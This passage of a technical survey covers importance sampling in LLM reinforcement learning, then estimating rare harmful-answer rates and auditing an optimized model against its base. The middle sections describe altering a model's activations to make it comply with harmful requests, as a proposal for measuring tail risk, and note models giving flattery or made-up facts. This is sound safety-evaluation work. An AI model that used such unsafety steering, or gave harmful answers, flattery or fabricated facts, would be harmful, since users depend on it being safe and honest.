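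*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap between the log probabilities that the trainer and the inference engine assign to the same token, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The average gap was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1 nat. The researchers then built an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and used it to train a 30-billion-parameter model. The training reward rose to 0.57 and then fell to 0.26 with a standard engine, but kept improving and reached 0.75 with the exact one. The two runs differed only in the engine, so rounding alone can ruin a training run.

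### Weights for tokens and for whole outputs

A training update is an average over outputs of

weight × advantage × gradient of the output's log probability

The advantage is the output's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the same prompt. The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the output more likely.

An output's weight is the product of its token ratios, so a KL(trainer || sampler) of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats for an output of 1,000 tokens. By the KL rule, importance sampling then needs about 22,000 outputs, but a training batch often holds only a few hundred. The table uses the Gaussian formula, which gives the ESS of a large sample as its size times exp(−2 × KL).

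| KL per token (nats) | KL per 1,000-token output (nats) | ESS of token weights | ESS of whole-output weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 82% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 99.8% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 98% | 0.0000002% |

Keeping the whole-output ESS above half the batch would require a KL below 0.35 nats per output, or 0.00035 nats per token. *TeamTR* (2026) measured how quickly importance weights deteriorate in a team of three language model agents built on Qwen3-8B. After an update to one agent, the ESS of the old outputs was 42% of the batch. After an update to a second agent, it was 18%, and the largest weight had risen from 87 to 312.

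Many systems therefore weight each token's part of the gradient by that token's own ratio, which usually stays close to 1. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects the choice of the next token given the preceding text, but not how often that preceding text appears. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that whole-output weights are correct when a single reward covers the whole output, as in a math problem with one final answer. Suppose two outputs begin with the same words but end differently, and the trainer now gives one of the endings a higher probability than the older copy did. Token weights treat the shared beginning identically in both outputs, whereas whole-output weights give it more influence in the output whose ending has become more likely.

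*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, multiplying the ratios from the start of the output up to the current token. This corrects for the preceding text without adding noise from later tokens. But the reward still depends on how the sampler, rather than the trainer, finished the output.

Another compromise uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. *VESPO* (2026) objects that this makes the weight independent of length. If every token ratio is 1.01, the true weight is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both.

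### What truncating or masking costs

*FP8-RL* (2026) describes limiting the largest weights as common practice. Truncation lowers every weight above some cap to the cap, and masking discards the outputs or tokens whose weights exceed it. Both methods prevent any single output from dominating an update, but the average is no longer correct.

Truncating or masking the weights can remove much of their total. If the log weights are Gaussian and the cap is 8, then at a KL of 2 nats per output the weights average 0.68 after truncation and 0.52 after masking, instead of 1. At 10 nats, the averages fall to 0.07 and 0.04. The update then reflects mostly outputs that the sampler writes about as often as the trainer does, and little of the behavior that the trainer has recently learned.

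Marek and Ryabinin identify a more specific problem. Suppose that every output earns the same reward, so there is nothing to learn. If the trainer wrote the outputs itself, the expected update would be zero, because the probability-weighted gradients cancel. They don't cancel when the sampler writes the outputs and the trainer uses no importance weights. The remaining update, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, pulls the trainer toward the sampler by reducing KL(sampler || trainer). The system then copies the trainer's parameters back to the sampler, whose outputs again differ slightly from the trainer's, and the error builds up over many steps. Exact weights remove the drift, but truncating them brings part of it back.

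Score centering, a proposed remedy, subtracts the expected gradient under the sampler at each token and needs no importance weights. It was tested on a 30-billion-parameter model with samplers of decreasing numerical precision. With the smallest reduction in precision, training was stable without any correction. With the largest, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, compared with 12% for truncated weights and less than 5% for every other method. When the sampler was out of date rather than imprecise, receiving new parameters only every 64 steps, combining score centering with truncated or masked weights worked best.

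Popular training methods multiply each token's update by the importance ratio and stop updating on a token once its ratio leaves a set range. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that, in common settings, the range limit provides the stability and the multiplication is unnecessary.

### ESS as a training alarm

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitored training by tracking the ESS as a share of the batch, along with accuracy and the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with outputs up to 10 steps old. Each batch held 512 outputs of at most 2,048 tokens. They truncated whole-output weights at 8, the setting that had postponed collapse longest in their earlier trials.

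The ESS declined first and then collapsed. The KL divergence jumped, and the reward and the accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smaller model on grade-school math, while stable runs kept a healthy ESS. They attribute the failures to a few outputs dominating each update, which made the updates noisy and pushed the model in bad directions. They don't state in which direction they computed the KL divergence. The sampler's outputs directly give KL(sampler || trainer), whereas the KL rule for sample size uses KL(trainer || sampler).

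Their remedy reduces the learning rate, the size of each update, when the ESS is low:

learning rate = normal rate × √(ESS share / ESS share with fresh outputs)

The square root comes from a rule of thumb for the type of optimizer used, which scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Here the ESS, calculated from the untruncated weights, replaces the batch size. If a batch of 512 has an ESS of 128, the learning rate halves. Since the ESS is never below 1, the rate for a batch of 512 can't fall below about 1/23 of normal.

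The denominator matters because even fresh outputs can have unequal weights. With no lag, the effective sample size (ESS) was 55% of the batch for outputs of up to 12,288 tokens. By the Gaussian formula, that corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.3 nats per output, or roughly 0.00002 nats per token at full length.

The full method also uses the baseline that minimizes the noise in the weighted updates. The table compares this method with synchronous training, which waits for fresh outputs at every step.

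| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, new method | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 steps | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH | 10 steps | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math with tools) | 2 steps | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

On the four processors used for the last task, the asynchronous run took about 42 hours and the synchronous run about 105. Part of the difference came from stopping after 220 steps instead of 300, but the asynchronous run was also about 1.8 times as fast per step. Training remained stable with outputs up to 128 steps old, although the speed gains had leveled off by 10 steps.

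### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes of mismatch. They run the trainer's software once more with the sampler's older parameters, which splits each token's log weight exactly:

log(trainer / sampler) = log(trainer / trainer's software with old parameters) + log(trainer's software with old parameters / sampler)

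The log ratio of the current trainer's probability for a token to the sampler's is the sum of two terms. The policy lag comes from parameter updates since the sampler's copy was made, and the numerical discrepancy comes from differences between the trainer's software and the sampler's. Suppose the sampler gives a token probability 0.50, the trainer's software gives it 0.49 with the sampler's parameters, and the current trainer gives it 0.60. The policy lag is then ln(0.60/0.49) ≈ 0.20 nats, and the numerical discrepancy is ln(0.49/0.50) ≈ −0.02 nats.

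Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on Countdown for 40 steps. With a low-precision sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token. With a sampler that kept its initial parameters, the policy lag grew a hundredfold. The lag can compound because it biases the next update, which moves the trainer further from the sampler. Token weights interrupt this loop as long as they are not too unequal.

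To predict when that stops being true, they apply the Gaussian formula to single tokens, using the per-token KL(sampler || trainer) estimated from the sampler's own text. (For Gaussian log weights, KL(trainer || sampler) has the same value.) The ESS should fall below one half at 0.35 nats per token.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the formula matched the measured ESS at step 10 and predicted that ESS would fall below one half at step 14. The measured ESS fell below one half at step 11, when the KL was only 0.15 nats per token and the formula still gave 74%. The log weights were not Gaussian because a few tokens had very large ratios, which raise chi-square far more than KL.

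Li and colleagues checked whether training had gone wrong by comparing each model with one trained on fresh outputs. They measured KL(trained model || freshly trained model) for the next token, on text generated by the starting model, and divided it by the KL between two independent fresh runs. A ratio near 1 means the model differs from a freshly trained one about as much as two fresh runs differ from each other. The table gives averages over three runs on Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 33.4% accuracy.

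| Training method with a stale sampler | Deviation, step 10 | Deviation, step 20 | Deviation, step 40 | Accuracy, step 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh outputs, for comparison | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57.6% |
| Score centering | 3.6 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 15.9% |
| Truncated token weights | 1.4 | 23.8 | 115 | 0.5% |
| Truncated token weights with resynchronization | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| Combined method | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 51.9% |

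Resynchronization copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler whenever the ESS falls below one half. The combined method adds score centering for the numerical discrepancy and a range limit on the policy lag. It needed one copy per run, while truncated weights needed two to five. It didn't save time in this experiment because outputs were short and each step took 113 seconds, compared with 50 seconds with fresh outputs.

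When Li and colleagues left out resynchronization, two of the three combined runs ended below the starting accuracy, with answers of about 26 tokens. Their deviation still stayed near 1. The models had changed on text that the starting model almost never writes, so a KL measured on the starting model's text could not detect the change. KL(trainer || starting model), measured on the trainer's own outputs, did detect it. In the failed runs, about 90% of that divergence came from tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 1 in 1,000, compared with at most 14% before the failures.

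### Does a falling ESS predict collapse?

Both studies found that the ESS fell before or around when training failed, but this timing is weaker evidence of an early warning than it looks. By the Gaussian formula, the ESS has already fallen to 10% of the batch when the KL reaches 1.15 nats per output. If the KL later rises to 20 nats, a chart will show the ESS collapsing before the KL explodes, even if one steady drift causes both. Huang and colleagues don't report how many steps of warning the ESS gave. Li and colleagues saved Qwen3-1.7B only every five steps, so they could not tell whether the deviation began exactly at step 11, when the ESS crossed one half.

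The success of these remedies doesn't show whether noise causes the instability either. A lower learning rate makes the updates less noisy, but it also slows the trainer's drift from the sampler. Resynchronization removes all the effects of lag, including biases unrelated to noise. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed learning rate one-tenth as large also made training more stable at a similar ESS, although the model learned more slowly and ended less accurate.

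In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) can predict collapse from the learning rate and the number of steps between sampler updates, without the ESS. They trained two Llama models, updating the sampler's parameters every 8, 16 or 32 steps. Runs were stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, runs with all three intervals collapsed at step 32. A longer interval should produce a lower ESS, so if the ESS determined the timing, runs with longer intervals should have collapsed sooner. But Song and colleagues recorded a collapse only when they updated the sampler, so the runs with an interval of 32 could have collapsed much earlier than step 32.

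The ESS can also give false alarms. With the low-precision sampler in Li and colleagues' experiments, the gap for long outputs was about 8.9 nats, enough to reduce a whole-output ESS to nearly zero. But training with truncated token weights stayed close to the fresh runs. The threshold of one half is meant for token weights and would be far too strict for whole outputs. *AIS* (2026) notes that the ESS doesn't show whether a correction is needed, and that it can understate the noise when large weights coincide with large advantages.

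The ESS can also miss failures. One of the three runs with truncated weights and resynchronization collapsed even though the system responded every time the ESS fell below one half. In the engine comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps while the estimated KL stayed nearly flat. That estimate took both the old and the new probabilities from the trainer's software, so it did not include the numerical discrepancy. An ESS calculated from the same ratios would have missed the problem too. Methods that flatten the weights to reach a chosen ESS, such as the one in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), also need a separate ESS calculated from the original weights, because the flattened weights meet the target by design.

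Li and colleagues independently tested the learning-rate rule by running Huang and colleagues' method on Qwen3-8B with a stale sampler. It reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for truncated token weights and 55.3% for fresh outputs. These were single runs, and Li and colleagues' main experiments used a simpler optimizer than the square-root rule assumes, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

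The ESS is therefore a useful alarm for policy lag, as long as engineers calibrate it for the type of weight, the output length and the software. Neither study fixed a threshold in advance and then counted correct warnings, false alarms and misses over many new runs, so the evidence that low ESS regularly accompanies collapse is stronger than the evidence that it predicts collapse. The evidence also doesn't establish that noisy updates cause the collapse.

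### Small lags and a large total distance

These measurements compare the trainer with a recent copy of itself, not with the base model. In Huang and colleagues' run on MATH, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 71.6%, while the ESS stayed high because the sampler was regularly updated to match the trainer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the sampler is the starting model until the first resynchronization. Copying the trainer's parameters to the sampler then resets the policy lag to zero but doesn't change the trainer's distance from the starting model.

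The total drift from many small lags depends on the directions in which the model moves. Suppose a run consists of 40 stretches of 10 steps, and each stretch shifts a Gaussian distribution by 0.1 nats without changing its width. The ESS within each stretch never falls below about 82%. The total KL is 4 nats if the shifts are in unrelated directions, but 160 nats if they are all in the same direction, because KL grows with the square of the total distance.

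Ma and colleagues estimate how useful old outputs are by assuming that KL(current model || older copy) grows in proportion to the number of training steps since the copy was made. This assumption fits updates in unrelated directions better than updates that steadily push the model toward reward. A penalty on KL(current model || base model) limits the current model's total distance from the base model, but it doesn't directly limit how far the older copy lags behind the current model. When Huang and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind to a run with outputs up to 12 steps old, training still collapsed.

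## Estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer

To measure how often a model gives a rare harmful answer, it can be better to sample from another model that behaves quite differently. This is unlike training on old outputs, where engineers try to keep the model that produced the outputs close to the one being trained.

Suppose a model usually refuses a harmful request but helps once in 10,000 attempts. If a tester makes the request 100 times, there is a 99% chance that the model will refuse every time. If users make the request a million times a day, the model will give about 100 harmful answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

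In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much small tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, without trying to trick them into complying, and used another model to judge the answers. The table compares one answer per request, built from the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

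| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column required more than 15 million answers. Importance sampling can reduce that number if the proposal gives harmful answers more often than the target does. The target is now the deployed model, and the proposal is a copy altered to be less safe.

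### The KL divergence of a rare event

The general theorem from the coin-toss section limits only the absolute error, which is tiny for a rare event even if the estimate is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which concerns the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

Let A be the event and let p now stand for the target's probability of A, the number we want. The restricted target keeps only the outcomes in A and divides their probabilities by p so that they add up to 1. Its weight relative to the proposal is

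w_A(x) = w(x)/p if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

Let KL_A be KL(restricted target || proposal), and let Y be a draw from the restricted target. If n = exp(KL_A + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

average of |estimate/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2 × √P(log w_A(Y) > KL_A + t/2)

If n = exp(KL_A − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(estimate/p ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(log w_A(Y) ≤ KL_A − t/2) / (1 − δ)

This result is the general theorem applied to the restricted target, with f equal to 1. Dividing the estimate by p gives the average of w_A over the draws, which is the plain estimate of the restricted target's total probability.

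If we sample from the model itself, every w is 1 and every harmful answer has w_A = 1/p. Then KL_A is log(1/p), and the required sample size is about 1/p. For p = 1/10,000, KL_A is 9.2 nats and the required sample size is about 10,000, but a sample of that size still has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer. Reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about 100/p draws, or a million.

The ideal proposal is the restricted target itself. KL_A is then zero, every weight equals p, and a single draw gives p exactly. Nobody can use this proposal, because calculating the weight requires knowing p, but a good proposal resembles it. It gives harmful answers often, and the proportions among them match those in the target.

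Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the theorem with 100 tosses of a fair coin and the event of 90 or more heads. The probability of this event is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The value they print must be a mistake, since it is smaller than the probability of any single sequence of 100 tosses. With a proposal coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL_A is 1.65 nats, and exp(KL_A) is about 5. About 510 draws from this proposal give a relative standard error of 10%. The same precision takes more than 10¹⁸ draws with the fair coin.

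Beh and colleagues show that the number of draws importance sampling needs can stop growing as an event gets rarer. In their example, the event is that a standard normal variable exceeds a high level. If the proposal is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the target restricted to that event, KL_A tends to 0.42 nats as the level rises. But the weights have infinite variance, and they conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work.

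### Seeing the event often is necessary but not enough

Let q be the proposal's probability of A. For any outcome in A, the proposal's probability is q times its probability given that A happens. The logarithm of w_A therefore splits into two parts, and averaging over the restricted target gives

KL_A = log(1/q) + KL(restricted target || restricted proposal)

The last term is never negative, so KL_A ≥ log(1/q), or

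q ≥ exp(−KL_A)

Beh and colleagues use this bound to compare proposals with direct sampling. A proposal with a KL_A of 2 nats must produce the event at least 14% of the time. If a proposal produces the event less often than the target does, its KL_A is above log(1/p), so it is worse than sampling from the target itself.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the second term can be large even when q is close to 1. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the same two problems in the variance. The variance of estimate/p is

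[(1 + chi-square within the event)/q − 1] / n

where chi-square compares the restricted target with the restricted proposal.

Suppose the target's harmful answers take two forms, each with probability 1 in 20,000. The altered model gives the first form half the time and the second once in a million. Among 500 draws, about 250 are harmful, all of the first form and all with the same weight. The estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true value of 1 in 10,000. Because the weights are equal, the ESS of the harmful answers is as high as it can be, and k-hat detects no heavy tail. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the proposal covers answers missing from the sample.

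### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues make each model more likely to comply with a harmful request by altering its internal activity as it writes. They can adjust the strength of this change. To choose the settings, they estimate KL_A for many candidates on a tenth of the requests, then use the candidate with the lowest value as the proposal for every request to that model.

With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with the 10,000-answer references. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They give the example of estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts on two models, and helped more when the behavior was rarer.

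A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the target. Two adjustments limit this distance.

The first is to mix the two models at every token, weighting the target's probabilities by α and the altered model's by 1 − α. The ratio of the target's probability to the mixture's then can't exceed 1/α for any token. Because the logarithm is concave, each token's log ratio is also at most 1 − α times what it was under the altered model alone. With α = 1/2, an answer whose log weight was 10 nats now has a log weight of at most 5. But the per-token limits multiply, so the limit of 2 per token still allows a 100-token answer a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Picking one model at random to write each whole answer, with probability α of picking the target, would cap the answer's weight at 1/α, and the estimate would never need many more than 1/α times as many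 samples as direct sampling.

The second adjustment is to sample the opening from the altered model and the rest from the target. Every later token then has a ratio of 1, so only the opening contributes to the log weight. If the two models differ by 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token answer accumulates 30 nats, while a 20-token opening accumulates 2. This works well if the opening largely determines whether the model refuses.

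### Where the estimates fail

When the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, the reference samples are too noisy to confirm the estimates. A reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and finding exactly one is consistent with any probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference was zero, which removed about 73% of requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo. This biases the remaining references upward. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 stays in the comparison only if its reference sample happens to contain a harmful answer, and the reference is then at least ten times too high. An accurate estimate would look too low, so the comparison cannot distinguish accurate estimates from ones that miss some kinds of harmful answer.

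Very small estimates are especially doubtful. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², too small to check by direct sampling. It may be this low only because the sample contained harmful answers Phi-4 would almost never write and missed its more natural ones. Another model's estimate for the same request was exactly zero. Innocuous rewording raised these estimates to 0.15% and 14%. High estimates are easier to check. Among 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, direct sampling of 100 answers found harmful ones for 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst rewordings.

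Liu and colleagues reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B, five times per category with 1,024 samples each. The last column gives the typical error of direct sampling with the same total number of answers.

| Category | Reference probability | Proposal's harmful share | Average estimate | Error | Typical error, direct sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 31% | 9% |
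| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% | 28% |

The proposal hardly raised the rate of harmful answers, and it halved the rate for hate and harassment. By the bound on q, the proposal was worse there than the model itself. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival method, and a better-tuned proposal might have done much better, but the results show how much importance sampling depends on that tuning.

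In another of their tests, the proposal produced the event often, but the estimates were still poor. A small story-writing model gave toxic continuations of one prompt about once in 80,000 attempts, and the proposal gave them 45% of the time. Over 40 runs, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, three times the true probability. With the same budget, direct sampling would have had a lower standard deviation, 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The reported ESS was 747, which would normally suggest an error of a few percent.

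Importance sampling also reproduces the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will appear as 2 in 10,000, however many samples the analyst draws. The method also changes the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model whose parameters are secret.

Yang and colleagues avoided both the judge and the noisy references by estimating how often a chosen token appears in a text. For each ordinary sample, they added up the model's probabilities for that token at every step until it first appeared. The average of these sums is the exact probability, and it can be measured precisely even if the token never appears. They used a retrained copy of the model as the proposal. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, 128 samples typically put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth. For events down to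 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The token's own probability was an obvious signal to train on, but a harmful answer may not have such a signal.

### Rare inputs instead of rare outputs

In earlier work, the randomness was in the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew random prompts and always took the model's most likely next token, so each prompt had only one possible output. They estimated the probability that this output would be a particular token, choosing tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Their models had one, two or four layers. They computed reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion prompts and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

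Two importance sampling methods favored prompts that raised the model's score for a chosen token. One chose each prompt token independently and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models. Both beat methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail.

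Importance sampling still requires finding prompts that produce the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Finding a prompt that produces a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that hash.

A developer needs both kinds of estimate, because the overall rate of harmful answers depends on which requests users make and how often the model answers each one harmfully.

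### A good proposal for one question

With the coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the proposal, a few hundred runs of 100 flips are enough to estimate the fair coin's chance of 90 or more heads. The same runs are useless for estimating its chance of 50 or fewer heads, which is 54%, because the proposal produces such a run only about once in 10²³ tries, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. KL(target || proposal) is 51 nats, but KL_A, which conditions the target on 90 or more heads, is only 1.65 nats.

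The usual diagnostics can therefore give a false alarm. In a sample of 1,000 runs of this coin, the ESS of all the weights is close to 1, because the run with the fewest heads has almost all the weight. Counting only the weights of runs with 90 or more heads gives an ESS of about 160, which is the relevant figure for that question.

The same problem arises when a safety team widens its definition of harm and reuses old samples. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal proposal for the original event gives zero probability to any outputs the wider definition adds. In their test, samples aimed at the most toxic stories gave an estimate within 3% of the reference, but reusing those samples after lowering the toxicity threshold gave an estimate 58% too low. Their own method samples from the target throughout, copying promising partial texts and dropping others while adjusting the weights to match.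 Its best versions were still within about 2% of the reference after the threshold was lowered.

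## Testing an optimized model against its base

The methods in the last section estimate the rate of a behavior chosen in advance. A developer who has just trained a model also wants to notice changes nobody thought to look for. If both models' output probabilities are available, the developer can compare them on the base model's outputs, which often exist already, and then on new outputs from the optimized model.

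### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts and draw n outputs from the base model. For each output, add up the log probabilities of its tokens under both models. Count only the tokens of the answer and treat the prompt as context, as *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) does in comparing quantized models, because neither model had to generate the prompt.
2. Subtract the base total from the optimized total to get each output's log weight. Convert these to weights and calculate their mean, the largest weight's share, the ESS and k-hat.
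3. Draw a few hundred outputs from the optimized model for the same prompts, score them under both models and average the log weights. Read the outputs with the highest log weights.

Both models should run on the same software, since rounding differences alone can distort the weights of long outputs. Sampling settings also matter, because many systems use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. If an optimized output contains a token the base model would have dropped, the output's base probability is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. Partly for this reason, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared models in *Sparse but Critical* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and never exceeds 0.69 nats.

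| Reading on base outputs | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean weight | Well below 1 | The sample lacks outputs that the optimized model often gives |
| Mean weight | Far above 1 | A rare, heavily weighted output turned up, or the probabilities are wrong |
| Largest weight's share | Above about 1% | One output has too much influence on any estimate |
| ESS | A small fraction of n | The base outputs are worth few optimized outputs |
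| k-hat | Above 0.7, or less for small samples | The usual standard error is unreliable |

The largest share, the ESS and k-hat describe only the weights in the sample, so outputs missing from the sample cannot affect them. The mean weight, which Chatterjee and Diaconis used for their lower bound, can be checked against its known expected value of 1. This check requires exact weights, which are available for two trained language models because each model's probabilities add up to 1.

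### A new behavior that the base sample misses

Suppose a behavior appears in 0.01% of the base model's outputs and 10% of the optimized model's, and training has scaled everything else down evenly. Outputs with the behavior have a weight of 0.10/0.0001 = 1,000. All others have a weight of 0.90/0.9999, or about 0.90. When a behavior's rate goes from b to a in this way, the divergence is

KL(optimized || base) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

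which is 0.69 − 0.09 = 0.60 nats here. The quantity 1 + chi-square is about 101, so the true ESS is 1% of the sample.

A developer who draws 1,000 base outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no instance of the behavior. If none appears, every weight is 0.90. The ESS is then 1,000, the largest share of the total weight is 0.1%, the smallest possible, and there is no tail to fit for k-hat. Two identical models would give the same readings, as in the counterexample from the section on Knuth's paths. Only the mean weight differs. It is 0.90 instead of 1 because the sample lacks the behavior found in a tenth of the optimized model's outputs.

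Self-normalizing removes this evidence. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives each output a weight of 1/1,000, so every estimate for the optimized model equals the base model's average. Suppose 20% of base outputs contain a list, and outputs with the new behavior never contain one. The plain estimate for the optimized model is 18%, which is correct, but the self-normalized estimate is 20%.

In the other 10% of samples, the behavior usually appears once. The mean weight is then 1.9, that one output has 53% of the total weight, and the ESS is 3.6. The same two models can therefore give perfect or terrible readings, depending on whether the sample includes a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 draws.

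The mean-weight check works well here because the other weights are all equal. Real training also changes wording and style, which makes those weights vary. Suppose the log weights of the ordinary outputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 nat, which corresponds to 0.5 nats of KL. The mean of 1,000 weights then has a standard error of 0.04, so a shortfall of 0.10 is noticeable. With a standard deviation of 2 nats, or 2 nats of KL, the standard error is 0.21 and the same shortfall can't be distinguished from noise. A low mean weight is therefore a useful warning sign only when the two models are otherwise close.

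### Measuring KL on the optimized model's outputs

The optimized model displays the new behavior in one output out of ten, so a sample of 44 outputs has a 99% chance of containing at least one instance. A sample from the base model needs about 46,000 outputs for the same chance. Each instance has a log weight of 6.9 nats, compared with −0.1 for every other output, so sorting the outputs from highest to lowest log weight puts the instances first.

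The average log weight of 100 optimized outputs gives an estimate of 0.60 nats for KL(optimized || base), with a standard error of 0.21. As in the three-outcome example, base outputs estimate it poorly. The usual sample of 1,000 base outputs gives −0.09 nats, although a KL divergence cannot be negative, and the self-normalized estimate is zero.

The direct method needs relatively few outputs even when the models are far apart. For Gaussian log weights at a KL of 10 nats, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5 nats, so 400 outputs from the optimized model give a standard error of 0.22 nats, about 2% of the KL. By the KL rule, importance sampling from the base would need around 22,000 outputs. The relative error of the direct estimate, √(2/(KL × n)), falls as the KL grows.

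Amini and colleagues reduce the noise further by replacing the log ratio of the chosen token, at each position in a sampled output, with its average over every possible next token. This average is the exact KL divergence for that step. The models have already calculated the probabilities it requires, so it adds little computation. The resulting estimate is still right on average and can never be negative. In their GPT-2 test, it had a standard deviation of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.16 for the simple average, which would need about twice as many outputs to match it.

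### What the base outputs still add

Even when optimized outputs are this informative, base outputs are still useful, mainly because people have often already spent time and money grading them. Suppose a safety team has graded 10,000 base outputs by hand. If the two models differ only by Gaussian drift of 0.5 nats, the ESS is about 37% of the sample, so for a typical question the old grades are as informative as roughly 3,700 new ones. In the example with the new behavior, they are as informative as about 100. Whatever the reason for the change, the team can use the base-sample diagnostics to check whether it can rely on its existing grades or has to grade new outputs.

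Base outputs are also better for finding behaviors that training has removed. If the example is reversed, so that the base model refuses 10% of requests and the optimized model refuses 0.01%, KL(optimized || base) is only 0.10 nats and the ESS is 90% of the sample. The mean weight is close to 1, and the largest is about 1.11. None of the warning signs in the table appear, although the model has almost stopped refusing. But about 100 of the 1,000 base outputs are refusals, each with a log weight of −6.9 nats, so a developer who reads the outputs with the lowest weights will find them quickly. The change is also easier to detect with KL(base || optimized), which is 0.60 nats.

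### How far post-training moves a model

Few published studies give the KL divergence between a current model and its base for whole outputs. Amini and colleagues report 6.76 nats, but for a small, old model that writes movie reviews. Most papers report an average per token, which the reader has to multiply by the output's length. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), for example, does not estimate the whole-output KL for its programming answers, which can be hundreds of tokens long.

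The average divergence per token can also look negligible when the change is decisive. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' own answers to competition math problems. The next-token distribution was nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions in the version trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% in the version trained under stricter limits. The changes were largest near the start of an answer, where the model settles on an approach, and mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed the distribution at far more positions.

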